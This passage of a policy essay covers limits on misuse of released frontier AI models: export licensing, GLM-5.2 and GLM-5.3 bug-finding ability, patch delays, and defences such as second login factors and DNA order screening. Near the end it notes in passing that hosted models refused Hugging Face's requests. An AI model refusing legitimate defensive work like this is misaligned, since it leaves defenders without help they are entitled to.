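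The most obvious ways to limit misuse after release are controls on hardware. Running a frontier model takes either scarce chips, which governments already control, or a rented cluster, whose owner knows who is paying. But chip controls act slowly, and they hinder training the next model more than running a released one briefly.

A government can also restrict access to a closed model that others might copy or learn from, though such controls can be clumsy. According to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

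Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, says it matches one of America's most restricted models at finding software flaws and is exactly what export controls were supposed to prevent. The comparison holds only for finding flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. So the American order did keep some hacking capability from foreign users, but a free model soon supplied part of it, enough to help an attacker looking for a way in.

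### Warning maintainers and strengthening defences

Other measures aim to make attacks fail whichever model the attacker uses. They reach private copies as well, which nothing above does.

Software maintainers benefit most from a warning before the weights are released. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the months when few others had a comparable model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on September 17, about three weeks after the weights became available to download. An assessment at that stage can still help organisations decide what to repair first, but attackers have had the model for as long as the assessors.

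Flaws also have to be patched after they are found, and most of those that Anthropic has reported have no known patch yet. The delay matters more for software that is rarely updated. Chrome updates itself on most computers within days, so a $20 attack on it may not stay useful for long. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists operating systems and network protocols among the targets in which Z.ai's models found flaws. Such code also runs in routers, factory equipment and medical devices, whose owners may update them once a year or never.

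Many defences work without any knowledge of the model. Amazon found that the FortiGate attacker had got in through weak passwords and management pages exposed to the internet, and usually gave up on better-protected networks. A second login factor would have stopped many of the break-ins. A bank that calls customers back on a known number before a large transfer defeats a cloned voice, whether the voice came from an open model or a subscription service.

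In biology, an attacker who has a model's advice may still have to order DNA. After the Microsoft researchers found the gap in the software that screens DNA orders, they worked with its makers to fix it before publishing. The improved tools caught 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work. They protect only against orders placed with companies that screen, and many countries don't require screening.

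The organisations that most need these defences often have the least money to pay for them. Hugging Face had engineers and powerful computers available when the hosted models refused its requests. A town council or a small hospital would have neither, so advice to keep a capable model ready is of little use to it. It would need help from a national response team or a security company that already has such a model running.
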